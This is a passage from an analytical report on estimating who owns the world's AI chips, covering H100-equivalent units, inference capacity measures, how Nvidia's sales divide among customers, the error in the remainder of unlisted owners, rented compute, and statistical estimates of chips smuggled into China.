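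Nvidia's H20 resembles chip B, with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but unusually fast memory. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e. It also says the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running models. On that view, the same chips would be equivalent to at least 1.5 million H100s for serving users, nearly seven times the H100e figure. The lower figure might be reasonable for a government worried about large training runs, but it would badly underestimate how many users those chips could serve.

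The H100e unit also doesn't account for software, and a chip with poor software may never get near its rated speed. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well Huawei's chips and software perform in practice, so converting Huawei's chips to H100e at their rated speed could overstate their value. The same conversion understates the H20's value for inference.

### The Inference Performance Index

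In November 2026 Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, a measure meant to deal with the memory problem (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when models work as *agents*, carrying out long tasks in many steps.

In the test workload described in the Russian trade-press report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, each request adds about 1,000 tokens to a context of 262,000 already in memory. Performance therefore depends heavily on the amount and speed of a chip's memory, and also benefits from fast links to other chips and support for low-precision arithmetic. One GB300, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell, equals eight H200s on this index but counts as only about 2.5 H100e.

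Li applied the index to the chips in Epoch AI's sales data and found that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for 8-bit compute. The 90% interval for the inference figure, 4.2 to 5.1, reflects uncertainty about shipments and the mix of hardware. Blackwell chips caused much of the difference. By mid-2026 they provided about 73% of the estimated inference capacity but only 50% of peak compute.

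These are calculated capacities, and the index ignores how mature a chip's software is. In a check with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half its calculated throughput. The growth rate would not change if every chip fell short by half, but if only Blackwell chips fell short by that much, inference capacity would have grown by between 2.9 and 4.6 times, depending on how much of the 2025 stock was already Blackwell. The lower end is not far above the growth in 8-bit compute.

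The gap between the two measures may also narrow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the total should slow towards it. According to the Russian report, the expected gain per chip from the GB300 to Nvidia's next platform, the VR200, is also smaller, at about 2.2 times, compared with eight times from the H200 to the GB300.

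*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the ratio of arithmetic to memory speed and capacity that AI agents need varies substantially with the model and the task. No single index can therefore rank chips for every use. The same chips could rank differently for an agent that operates a computer than for a chatbot that answers short questions.

The choice of unit can considerably change estimates for non-reporting actors. The Blackwell shares imply that an H100e of Blackwell chips has about 2.7 times the agentic inference capacity of an average H100e of other chips. An actor with 5% of the world's compute and no Blackwell chips would have about 2.7% of its inference capacity if its chips were typical of non-Blackwell hardware. It could have considerably more if it held a large stock of H20s. An estimator can calculate both compute and inference capacity from separate counts of each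 type of chip, but not from a total recorded only in H100e.

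## Subtracting known owners, and what the remainder can bound

To subtract the known owners' chips from the world total, an estimator first has to work out how many each of them holds.

### Dividing Nvidia's sales among its customers

Nvidia sold over 13 million of the 20 million H100e that buyers acquired through 2025. Many of its chips pass through server makers, so a list of its direct customers does not reliably show who owns them. Epoch AI instead starts from Nvidia's remarks to investors about the share of data-centre revenue that comes from its largest final customers.

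| Quarter ending | Nvidia's term | Share of data-centre revenue | Companies Epoch AI takes this to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud service providers | about 45% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| January 2025 | Large cloud service providers | about 50% | the same four |
| April 2025 | Large cloud service providers | just under 50% | the same four |
| July 2025 | Large cloud service providers | about 50% | the same four |
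| January 2026 | Hyperscalers | slightly over 50% | the same four and Meta |

The share stays near half, but the companies it covers change. The earlier figures exclude Meta because it doesn't rent out cloud computing. With Meta included, the five companies' share in mid-2025 was closer to 60%. Overlooking this change would cause an error of about ten percentage points, and each point of Nvidia's cumulative sales equals about 130,000 H100e.

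Nvidia does not disclose how much each company buys, so the split comes from analysts. Bloomberg's estimates through January 2025 attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google. The research firm Omdia, which counted chips instead of revenue, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 in 2024, more than twice as many as Meta, with Amazon, Google and Oracle further behind. Omdia's total is well below Epoch AI's own, so Epoch AI uses only Omdia's proportions and scales them to fit Bloomberg's level. Comparing the two sources can therefore test the split between companies, but not the size of their combined purchases.

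These are shares of all Nvidia's revenue, including gaming cards. Data centres brought in about 88% of that revenue in 2024, so 9.5% of total revenue is about 11% of data-centre revenue. The table shows the rounded results and the shares Epoch AI adopted for 2025.

| Company | Share of data-centre revenue, 2024 | Adopted for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% |
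| Amazon | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% |

Meta's estimated share of Nvidia's data-centre output rises from 11% to 13% in 2025 because of a check against its capital spending. At 11%, the share of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen that year, which is hard to believe when it was expanding its AI data centres so quickly. At 13%, Meta would have spent roughly $26 billion of its $72 billion in capital spending on Nvidia equipment, or 36%.

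This check can expose an implausible share, but it can't determine the correct one. When Epoch AI tried to estimate Nvidia purchases directly from capital spending, it got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, both below the adopted figures. The method works even less well for Google, which spends heavily on its own TPUs, and for Amazon, whose capital spending includes warehouses.

Epoch AI had no analysts' breakdown of sales by customer for 2025, so it chose shares that would fit Nvidia's statements. That fit therefore doesn't test the method. The estimate for Oracle can be checked separately. It implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025, and Oracle's largest site, in Abilene, Texas, held about 250,000 by September. A company could plausibly have half of its purchases at its main site, but a somewhat larger or smaller share would also be plausible.

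Turning shares of revenue into chips takes one more adjustment, because large buyers pay less. If they account for a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, then

chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If h is 50% and the large companies get a discount of 5 to 10%, they receive 3 to 6% more chips than we would estimate from their spending alone. Ignoring the discount would count about 200,000 to 400,000 H100e of the known owners' compute as part of the remainder.

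### The other known owners

Custom chips are easier to assign to owners. Through 2025, Epoch AI attributes every TPU to Google and every Trainium to Amazon, since it knows of no completed sales to anyone else. That will not hold for 2026, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs and may end up owning 10 to 20% of that year's production.

AMD's chips are harder to assign to owners. Omdia estimates that Meta bought about half of the main AI chips AMD sold in 2024, and Microsoft about 30%. Epoch AI doubts that two buyers took so much, and its estimate of Meta's share for 2025 ranges from 30 to 60%. Huawei's chips all go into a single category for Chinese customers, along with the chips that Nvidia and AMD sold legally in China.

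The count for xAI comes from its two large data centres in Memphis, which held about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Most chips are counted only once they are running, so the count tends to understate what xAI owned.

These allocations imply that the five large American companies held 71% of world AI compute at the end of 2025. Their share was 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their share of Nvidia chips alone was lower, at around 60%, mostly because the total also includes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

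### Converting power into chips

Some companies disclose electrical power instead of chips. The conversion is simple once the estimator knows how much power each installed chip needs:

capacity in H100e = power of the computing equipment × H100e per megawatt

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, provides the best calibration because it has published both its chip count and its power capacity. During 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per chip. Nearly all the chips were H100s and H200s, which are rated at 700 watts each. The remaining power went to processors, memory, networking and other equipment. Dividing the megawatts by 700 watts would therefore give about twice the actual number of chips.

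Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reaches almost the same figure by a different method. It takes the power rating of a complete server and adds 14% for other equipment, which gives 1,453 watts per H100. The table applies this method to several chips.

| Chip | Power per installed chip | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 926 W | 0.32 | about 350 |
| H100 and H200 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | about 690 |
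| Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | about 750 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 2,090 W | 2.53 | about 1,210 |

For OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, the conversion has four steps:

1. Decide what the 1.9 gigawatts covers. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it means only the computing equipment. Otherwise it also includes cooling and other overheads, and the usable power is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.
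2. Allow for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's own number. The median after these adjustments is 1,950 megawatts.
3. Work out the mix of chips. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so the model assumes that each year's additions match what Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier. That gives about three H100s or H200s for every two Blackwell chips.
4. Multiply. This mix provides around 945 H100e per megawatt, so 1,950 megawatts is about 1.84 million H100e.

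The full model's median is 1.74 million, a little lower partly because it also includes some A100s. If all the power had gone to H100s, the estimate would be about 1.3 million, and if it had all gone to GB200s, about 2.4 million. The chip mix therefore affects the estimate more than rounding the power to 1.9 gigawatts does.

Spending provides a separate estimate:

capacity in H100e = yearly spending on rented chips ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

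OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. From this, Epoch AI estimates the rate of spending at the end of the year and converts it to 1.64 million H100e, close to the estimate based on power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power, so the close match in 2025 may be partly luck.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's figure probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. These chips may amount to 25% of OpenAI's fleet, or over 400,000 H100e.

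For an owner that does not report, the chip mix can be the largest unknown. If satellite images showed a site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment, the site could hold 35,000 H100 equivalents if the chips were A100s, or 121,000 if they were GB200s. Nvidia's overall sales mix is a reasonable guess for a company that buys freely, but it could be badly wrong for a buyer under export controls.

None of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e belongs in the subtraction by owner, which already counts them under Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and other cloud companies.

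### The remainder and its error

Because the remainder is the difference between two estimates, it inherits the errors of both. Suppose that the total is 20 million H100e, give or take 2 million, and that known owners hold 17 million, give or take 1 million. These numbers are invented, though close to the real ones. The remainder is 3 million. If the two errors are independent, its margin is

√(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.2 million

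so the remainder lies between about 0.8 and 5.2 million. At worst the total is 2 million too high and the holdings 1 million too low, or the other way round. The margin is then 3 million, and the remainder could be anything from zero to 6 million.

The inputs were off by 10% and 6%, but the margin of error on the remainder is about 75% if those errors are independent and 100% in the worst case. The remainder is much smaller than the two numbers subtracted to get it, yet it keeps most of their error, so it gets harder to measure as the known owners' share of the world's chips grows.

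The errors are rarely independent, because one set of sales figures usually feeds both sides of the subtraction. If r is the correlation between the two errors, then

margin² = 2² + 1² − 2 × r × 2 × 1

The margin falls to 1.7 million when r is 0.5 and to 1 million when r is 1. It rises to the worst case of 3 million when r is −1.

When Epoch AI revised Amazon's Trainium2 sales, it lowered both the world total and Amazon's holdings by 740,000 H100e, so the error cancelled out of the remainder.

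Errors in Nvidia's prices partly cancel when the known owners' holdings are subtracted from the total. If a wrong price makes the count of Nvidia chips 10% too low, the total is too low by 1.3 million H100e. The known owners' holdings are calculated as shares of that count, so they are also 10% too low. After the subtraction, the only error left is in the unlisted owners' share, which is about a quarter of Nvidia's total and is too low by about 330,000 H100e.

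An error in the share assigned to known owners carries over in full to the remainder. If the five large companies own 55% of Nvidia's chips but the estimate assigns them 60%, the remainder is 650,000 H100e too low, even if the total is accurate. The imprecision of Nvidia's "about 50%" can therefore affect the remainder more than uncertainty about the price of an H100.

Errors can also add up. Suppose a cloud company resells 100,000 H100e of used chips to a firm that reports nothing, and an estimator removes them from the world total as scrap but still counts them in the cloud company's holdings. The total is then 100,000 too low and the known holdings 100,000 too high, so the remainder is 200,000 too small.

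Published intervals for individual owners don't show how the errors in those estimates are correlated. Epoch AI's range for Meta's Nvidia chips is 1.43 to 2.38 million H100e, and for Google's it is 0.95 to 1.59 million. The ranges overlap, but Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that this does not mean Google might own more Nvidia chips than Meta. Much of each range comes from uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales, and an error there would move both estimates in the same direction. To get a margin of error for the remainder, it is safer to subtract the holdings from the total within each draw of the Monte Carlo simulation, so that both use the same prices and sales.

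Subtracting running chips from delivered ones also inflates the remainder. CoreWeave was running an estimated 781,000 H100e at the end of 2025 but probably owned 852,000, a difference of 71,000.

### What the remainder can bound

No single unlisted owner can hold more than all unlisted owners together, so the upper end of the remainder is a cap on what each of them holds. In the invented example, the cap is 5.2 million H100e, or 6 million in the worst case.

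The cap depends on two conditions, the first being that the total is complete. If a maker outside the sales data has sold a million H100e to an unlisted buyer, the true remainder is a million higher. Omitting chips that a known owner holds doesn't affect the cap. For example, Epoch AI leaves Meta's and Microsoft's custom chips out of its totals.

Overstating the known holdings can also make the cap too low, so that an unlisted owner could exceed it. Every H100e wrongly credited to Microsoft or Google lowers the cap by one, whether the estimator made the error or the company exaggerated its fleet in public. Low estimates for the known owners therefore give a safer cap, even where a higher figure is more likely.

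The remainder sets no useful minimum for a named actor. If unlisted actors hold 3 million H100e in total, any one of them could have none. Showing that an actor has any chips usually takes direct evidence, such as an invoice, a company filing or an identified site. In principle, the estimator could also show that the other unlisted actors together hold too few chips to account for the remainder, but that would require knowing about nearly all of them.

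The rounded figures for the end of 2025 look like this:

| Owner | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Five large American companies | 14.2 |
| Chinese customers, excluding smuggled chips | 1.0 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Everyone else | 3.4 |
| Total | 20 |

Most of the 3.4 million probably belongs to businesses that have no reason to hide but do not appear in the table. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own the majority. Tesla, also in the remainder, told investors it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025. If "sovereign AI" customers got 15% of Nvidia's chips in 2025, in line with their share of its revenue, they bought roughly 1.3 million H100e, though many of them are also neoclouds. For comparison, Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China is 660,000 H100e, about a fifth of the remainder.

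Nobody has added up these ordinary owners' holdings one by one, and the available estimates do not fully account for the remainder. CoreWeave cites a third-party estimate that it is larger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined. If that refers to computing capacity, those 15 own less than 0.85 million H100e. Subtracting that amount, Tesla's chips and the median estimate for smuggling leaves about 1.8 million H100e, half of the remainder, for neoclouds elsewhere, smaller neoclouds, other businesses and research laboratories. They could own that much, but this is inferred from the kinds of companies known to buy chips.

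The same comparison makes a very large secret owner less plausible than the cap alone suggests. An unlisted company with 2 million H100e would have more than twice as much compute as CoreWeave. If it sold that compute, people in the industry would know about it. A state that used its chips only for itself would be harder to notice, though it would still need buildings for them and a great deal of power.

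### The Oracle correction

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) presented its ownership estimates on 6 April. Nine days later, Epoch AI corrected an error in them. It had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", the category for unlisted owners, so it had counted them twice. This inflated both "Other" and the world total by around 1 million H100e.

The error was 5% of the total but almost 30% of the remainder of 3.4 million H100e. For those nine days, unlisted owners appeared to hold an extra million H100e that did not exist, which is more than all of CoreWeave's chips.

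An earlier post by Epoch AI put the large companies' share at about two-thirds, compared with 71% now. The difference probably comes from different estimates of total compute. If the five companies hold 14.2 million H100e, that is 68% of a total of 21 million but 71% of a total of 20 million.

Checking whether the holdings of all owners, including "Other", add up to total sales can reveal this kind of error. After the correction, they did add up. The check would not find chips assigned to the wrong owner, since the sum stays the same. It also would not help if "Other" were calculated purely by subtraction, because the sum would then always match total sales.

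Understating the remainder would be more dangerous than overstating it for someone looking for hidden chips. An extra million H100e in "Other" might prompt a needless search. But subtracting Oracle twice would have left a remainder of about 2.4 million, and a real owner of a million H100e might no longer have stood out.

### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have worked with a similar subtraction for decades. At a plant that handles plutonium, they calculate

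material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If nobody has taken anything and every measurement is perfect, the result is zero. In practice it almost never is, because scales and chemical analyses have errors and some material sticks to pipes. Before treating a positive result as a sign of theft, inspectors therefore calculate its standard error (the typical size of its random error) and check whether the result is too large for measurement error to explain.

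A common rule is to set the alarm threshold at about 1.65 standard errors, which gives a 5% chance of a false alarm. A loss of exactly that size would trigger the alarm only half the time. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be about 3.3 standard errors.

Losses are hard to detect at large plants. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the standard error is 1%, or 80 kilograms, inspectors can reliably detect only losses of about 260 kilograms or more. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors therefore use seals, cameras and visits as well as the books.

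The same rule applies to the invented chip example if its margins are standard errors. With a standard error of 2.2 million H100e, the alarm would be set 3.7 million above the expected figure, and a hidden stock would have to be about 7.4 million to be detected reliably. If shared inputs and better data reduced the standard error to 0.7 million, reliable detection would still require a hidden stock of about 2.3 million, which is more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

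Chips are also harder to account for than plutonium because nobody takes a physical inventory of the world's chips, as a plutonium plant does at the end of each period. The expected remainder for plutonium is zero, but the remainder for chips is always large because ordinary businesses own many of them. An estimator would first have to predict how many, and the error in that prediction adds to the other errors. A single year's remainder is therefore weak evidence of concealment. A sudden jump between two years might be stronger evidence, because constant errors, such as always omitting the same chipmaker, mostly cancel when the two years are compared.

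### Lists of known sites

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al.) estimates that its list of systems covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity in early 2025.

At that coverage, subtracting the listed sites from the total gives no useful bound on what non-reporting actors hold. A list with 15% of a 20 million H100e stock leaves out 17 million, most of which the large American companies own. The missing sites are also not a random sample, because a company that wants customers or investors has reason to publicise its data centres, while a government laboratory may have reason not to. It would therefore be risky to estimate a country's total by multiplying its listed capacity by the world average of five to ten.

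Site lists give a lower bound for particular owners, and they can also shrink the remainder. If researchers identified a million H100e at the sites of unlisted neoclouds, the remainder would fall from 3.4 million to 2.4 million H100e, which would also lower the cap on the holdings of everyone still in it. This works only if the estimator knows who owns the chips, because the company using them may not be the owner. Oracle, for example, owns the chips that OpenAI uses in Abilene.

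### Rented chips

Even a perfect remainder would limit only the compute an actor owns, not what it rents. In December 2025, the Chinese internet company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). These chips equal about 38,000 H100e, and a count by owner puts them in "Other", under the Japanese provider. Such contracts are legal under current American law, although Nvidia is not allowed to sell the same chips to Tencent.

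King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated how much compute is on the rental market. King started with the 20 million H100e sold through 2025. Subtracting Chinese purchases and chips owned by companies that offer no cloud services, such as Meta, leaves about 16 million. The leading American AI laboratories use about 5 million of those, leaving 11 million. King's final figure of about 9 million also seems to allow for unlisted owners who keep their chips for themselves.

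The figure of 5 million for the laboratories is reasonable. Epoch AI's medians for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind total 4.5 million at the end of 2025, and King includes data centres that opened as late as May 2026.

But the 9 million is a loose upper bound. Most of these chips presumably have paying customers already, often on multi-year contracts. Some were not yet running; Epoch AI estimates that only about 69% of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were in operation. Google also uses AI chips for products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI's median estimates imply that about 0.7 million H100e went to internal work outside DeepMind, and those chips would remain in the count if only the laboratories' share were subtracted.

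King estimates from press reports and company statements that Chinese companies rent at least 670,000 H100e, and thinks the true number is probably close to this lower bound if the reports are accurate. The upper bound is about 13 times as high. Cloud providers could narrow the range from their customer records, but King knows of none that shares this information with the public or the American government.

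The rentable stock is nearly three times the ownership remainder. Adding the two would count many chips twice, because the neoclouds in the remainder rent out their chips. It is better to bound an actor's total use by subtracting what known users have from the chips in operation. Assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. The five leading developers used about 6.1 million of them, based on Epoch AI's median estimates, which is consistent with Epoch AI's earlier finding that they probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. About 10 million are left, including all the chips that run Meta's recommendation systems and serve ordinary cloud customers. For a company that can rent freely, that 10 million is the only upper bound this subtraction gives.

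Chains of rental contracts make users harder to trace. Microsoft rents some computing from neoclouds and rents it out again, so one chip can have an owner, a middleman and a user who never deals with the owner. Company accounts show only the largest renters. In the first quarter of 2026, two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, accounted for 45% and 20% of CoreWeave's $2 billion in revenue, and no other customer exceeded 10%.

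A customer accounting for just under 10% of CoreWeave's revenue would pay it about $800 million a year. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, Epoch AI's median price for large contracts like Meta's, that would rent roughly 68,000 H100e for the year. A company that spread its contracts over several providers could rent several times as much without appearing as a major customer in any one provider's accounts.

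## Estimating transfers that leave no record

Sales records list the wrong owner for smuggled chips. Analysts estimate how many chips this affects from indictments, customs data and reporters' interviews with sellers. Most of the cases they use are allegations that no court has yet ruled on.

### Scaling up the alleged cases

Epoch AI makes two estimates of the compute smuggled through 2025 and then blends them. The first, the diversion estimate, starts with chips that allegedly left their declared buyers for China:

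smuggled capacity = capacity in alleged cases × share of it that is accurate ÷ detection rate

The *detection rate* is the share of unrecorded transfers that becomes publicly known. The list of cases for 2024 and 2025 has twelve entries:

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Servers made by Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
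| Ten smaller cases | about 28,000 | about 28,000 |
| Published total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

Two cases make up almost 90% of the capacity, and both are in dispute. In one, American prosecutors allege a scheme to send $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro's servers to China. Fortune (2026) reports that a co-founder of the company has pleaded not guilty and that Supermicro itself is not a defendant. In the other case, Megaspeed denies the allegations against it.

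Dividing 282,000 by a detection rate of 25% gives about 1.1 million H100e, more than twice the published median of 530,000 for this side. Most of the gap comes from discounts that Epoch AI applies before dividing by the detection rate. It counts between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers, because the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China but states elsewhere that most of them went there. For Megaspeed, it uses a range of zero to 50,000 chips. It also assumes that reporting is 80% accurate overall, with a 90% interval from 61% to 94%.

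Taking the middle of each range gives this rough reconstruction:

| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| All alleged cases | 282,000 |
| After the Supermicro and Megaspeed discounts | about 190,000 |
| After the 80% accuracy discount | about 152,000 |
| Divided by a 25% detection rate | about 610,000 |
| Published median | about 530,000 |

The remaining difference may come from the detection rate. The main text of the model's description gives the rate a 90% interval of 10 to 80%, but a note gives 10 to 60%. Both passages state a median of about 25%. If the rate has a lognormal distribution (a skewed curve often used for quantities that cannot be negative), the narrower interval has a median of 24.5% and the wider one has a median of 28%. At 28%, the calculation gives about 540,000, with an interval of roughly 170,000 to 1.6 million. This is close to the published interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million,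 while the narrower range for the rate would put the lower end near 220,000. The published results therefore seem to come from the wider range, although the description does not confirm this.

Epoch AI also says the true total almost certainly exceeds 300,000. This is hard to reconcile with its diversion estimate, whose median of 530,000 and lower end of 180,000 imply almost a one in five chance that the total is below 300,000.

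### Where the 25% comes from

No one has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI draws on estimates that 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud are detected, reasoning that chip smuggling involves financial fraud and is therefore more like these crimes than like drug smuggling. It also argues that detection is easier than interception, because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier deals.

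Interceptions seem to be small. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports customs seizures of just over $25 million, across at least five cases, linked to one suspected network. That is 1% of the value in the Supermicro allegation.

The analogies are weaker in other ways. Tax authorities can audit taxpayers at random and compare the results with what ordinary enforcement finds, but no published audit of chip buyers does the same. The share of schemes detected can also differ greatly from the share of chips detected, because large schemes are more likely to attract attention. For example, if 90 schemes each move 1,000 H100e and two each move 100,000, the total is 290,000 H100e. If investigators find both large schemes and 21 small ones, they have detected 25% of the schemes but 76% of the capacity. Dividing the detected 221,000 H100e by 0.25 would give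 884,000, about three times the true total.

The detection rate also depends on how the evidence was collected, so a rate that suits a list of indictments and press investigations can't be applied to a list of shipping records. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. Dividing that by 25% gives $54 million, far less than the billions alleged in the two largest cases.

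New cases further complicate these estimates. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes a later investigation by The Information, which alleges that a network moved around 240,000 H100s, H200s and A100s into China. HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls* reports that Reuters could not verify the claim and that Nvidia has called such claims "far-fetched".

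If we count all those chips as H100s and assume no overlap with the April list, the alleged capacity rises from 282,000 to 522,000 H100e. Keeping the detection rate at 25% would then raise the undiscounted total from 1.1 million to 2.1 million. But if the allegation is true and the transfers took place before 2026, they were part of the total all along. Since more of the total is now known, some of the adjustment should be to the detection rate, though how much is a matter of judgement.

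### Counting sellers

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, start from the market inside China:

chips smuggled in a year = number of sellers × chips per seller

The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers in July 2024. Grunewald and Fist assume that the true number could be half or double that, with a 90% interval of 38 to 150. They let the average volume range from 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. Multiplying the geometric means of the two ranges gives

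75 sellers × 1,565 chips ≈ 118,000 chips

Their full model gives a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024. It includes a 20% chance that a few much larger buyers were also diverting chips, and a 5% chance that the whole framework is wrong. In 2023 the same researchers had put the median for 2024 at only 12,500, even assuming a concerted smuggling effort.

The volume per seller is the weakest input. The news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggest an average of only about 200 chips a year, the bottom of their range. With 70 sellers, that would be 14,000 chips, a tenth of their median estimate. They set the range higher because reporters had also heard of single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, though they acknowledge that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders.

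They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. Among listings that stated a quantity, the average was about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applying those averages to every listing gives a total of about 98,000 chips. But only one of the sites showed quantities, and only for some listings. Several sellers may have advertised the same chips, and some listings were probably fake. Even an accurate total would measure the stock on offer at one date rather than the flow over a year.

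Epoch AI adapts this method for its second estimate, which covers resale. It keeps the same number of sellers for 2024 but widens the interval for 2025 to 20 to 200 sellers, because there was less reporting that year. It also allows for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, when American rules blocked sales of the H20. It then divides the result by 82%, its median estimate of the share of smuggled chips that passes through sellers whom reporters could find.

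The simulation also has to specify how much sellers differ from one another. Applying one drawn volume to all sellers makes the total as uncertain as that one number, while drawing a separate volume for each makes the range too narrow, because high and low draws mostly cancel. Epoch AI compromises by combining one shock that affects the whole market with further variation between sellers.

Using one shared draw of sales volume for all sellers, rather than a separate draw for each, affects the median as well as the range. If volumes follow a lognormal curve with 95% of sellers between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, the median seller sells about 1,600, but a few very large sellers raise the average to about 2,700. With 75 sellers, a shared draw gives a median total of about 118,000 chips a year, while separate draws give about 200,000.

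The resale side ends up with a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025 and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Blending the two sides

Epoch AI combines the diversion and resale estimates by repeatedly drawing one value from each and taking a weighted average, with more weight on diversion. The result is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The top of this interval is 5.5 times the bottom, compared with about 9 times for diversion alone and 10 times for resale alone.

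Averaging narrows the interval because a high draw from one distribution is often averaged with a low draw from the other. It also raises the median because both distributions have long upper tails. The description does not give the weights, but independent draws weighted 60 to 40 come close to the published median and interval.

It is doubtful that the two estimates are independent, because they share some sources. Five cases appear on both lists, but they total only about 9,000 H100e. There may be a larger overlap. The resale estimate draws on the Financial Times' report of more than $1 billion in smuggled chips during the H20 ban, and Epoch AI says it is unclear how many of those chips also appear in the Supermicro indictment. If the Supermicro case is much smaller than alleged, both estimates might be too high.

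If both sides were always wrong in the same direction and to the same degree, the same 60 to 40 weights would give a median of about 600,000 and an interval of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million. Treating the two sides as alternative models and picking one at random for each draw gives almost the same interval. A cautious upper bound is therefore about 1.9 million instead of 1.6 million.

### How the public estimates compare

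The table gives medians in H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (17,500–780,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The first two entries for 2024 come from the same CNAS model. ChinaTalk counts every chip as one H100e, while Epoch AI's figure is lower because it treats about a third of the chips as A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates about 30% more chips than ChinaTalk but 54% more capacity, because it assumes more of them were Blackwells.

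The estimates agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. ChinaTalk adopts the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI uses the CNAS ranges for sellers and volumes, so an error in those ranges would affect all three estimates.

ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 H100e before the Supermicro indictment became public. It then raised the lower bound on smuggling in its simulation, which increased the median by 30% to 312,000. The extra 72,000 is about half of what Epoch AI attributes to the case at face value. In the reconstruction above, the same case contributes about 340,000 H100e after discounts and scaling. The indictment adds nearly five times as much in the reconstruction as in ChinaTalk's model because the reconstruction treats it as a sample of a larger total, while ChinaTalk treats it as a new minimum.

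The alleged transfers predated the indictment, so the revision reflects how incomplete the earlier evidence was. The upper end of the revised interval for 2025 is only 3.2 times the lower end, which seems narrow for an estimate that one document had just changed by 30%.

ChinaTalk's interval for the two years together has the opposite problem. ChinaTalk adds the yearly low ends (17,500 + 176,000 = 193,500) and the yearly high ends (780,000 + 565,000 = 1,345,000). Adding the ends this way is correct only if the errors for 2024 and 2025 are perfectly correlated. Otherwise, the interval for the total should be narrower.

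Trade statistics provide some evidence that does not rely on sellers or indictments. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the value per H100e in the Supermicro allegation, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100e. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because two countries' trade figures can differ when they value goods differently or disagree about where a shipment came from. These figures also cover only the route from Malaysia to China.

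### The balance for one company

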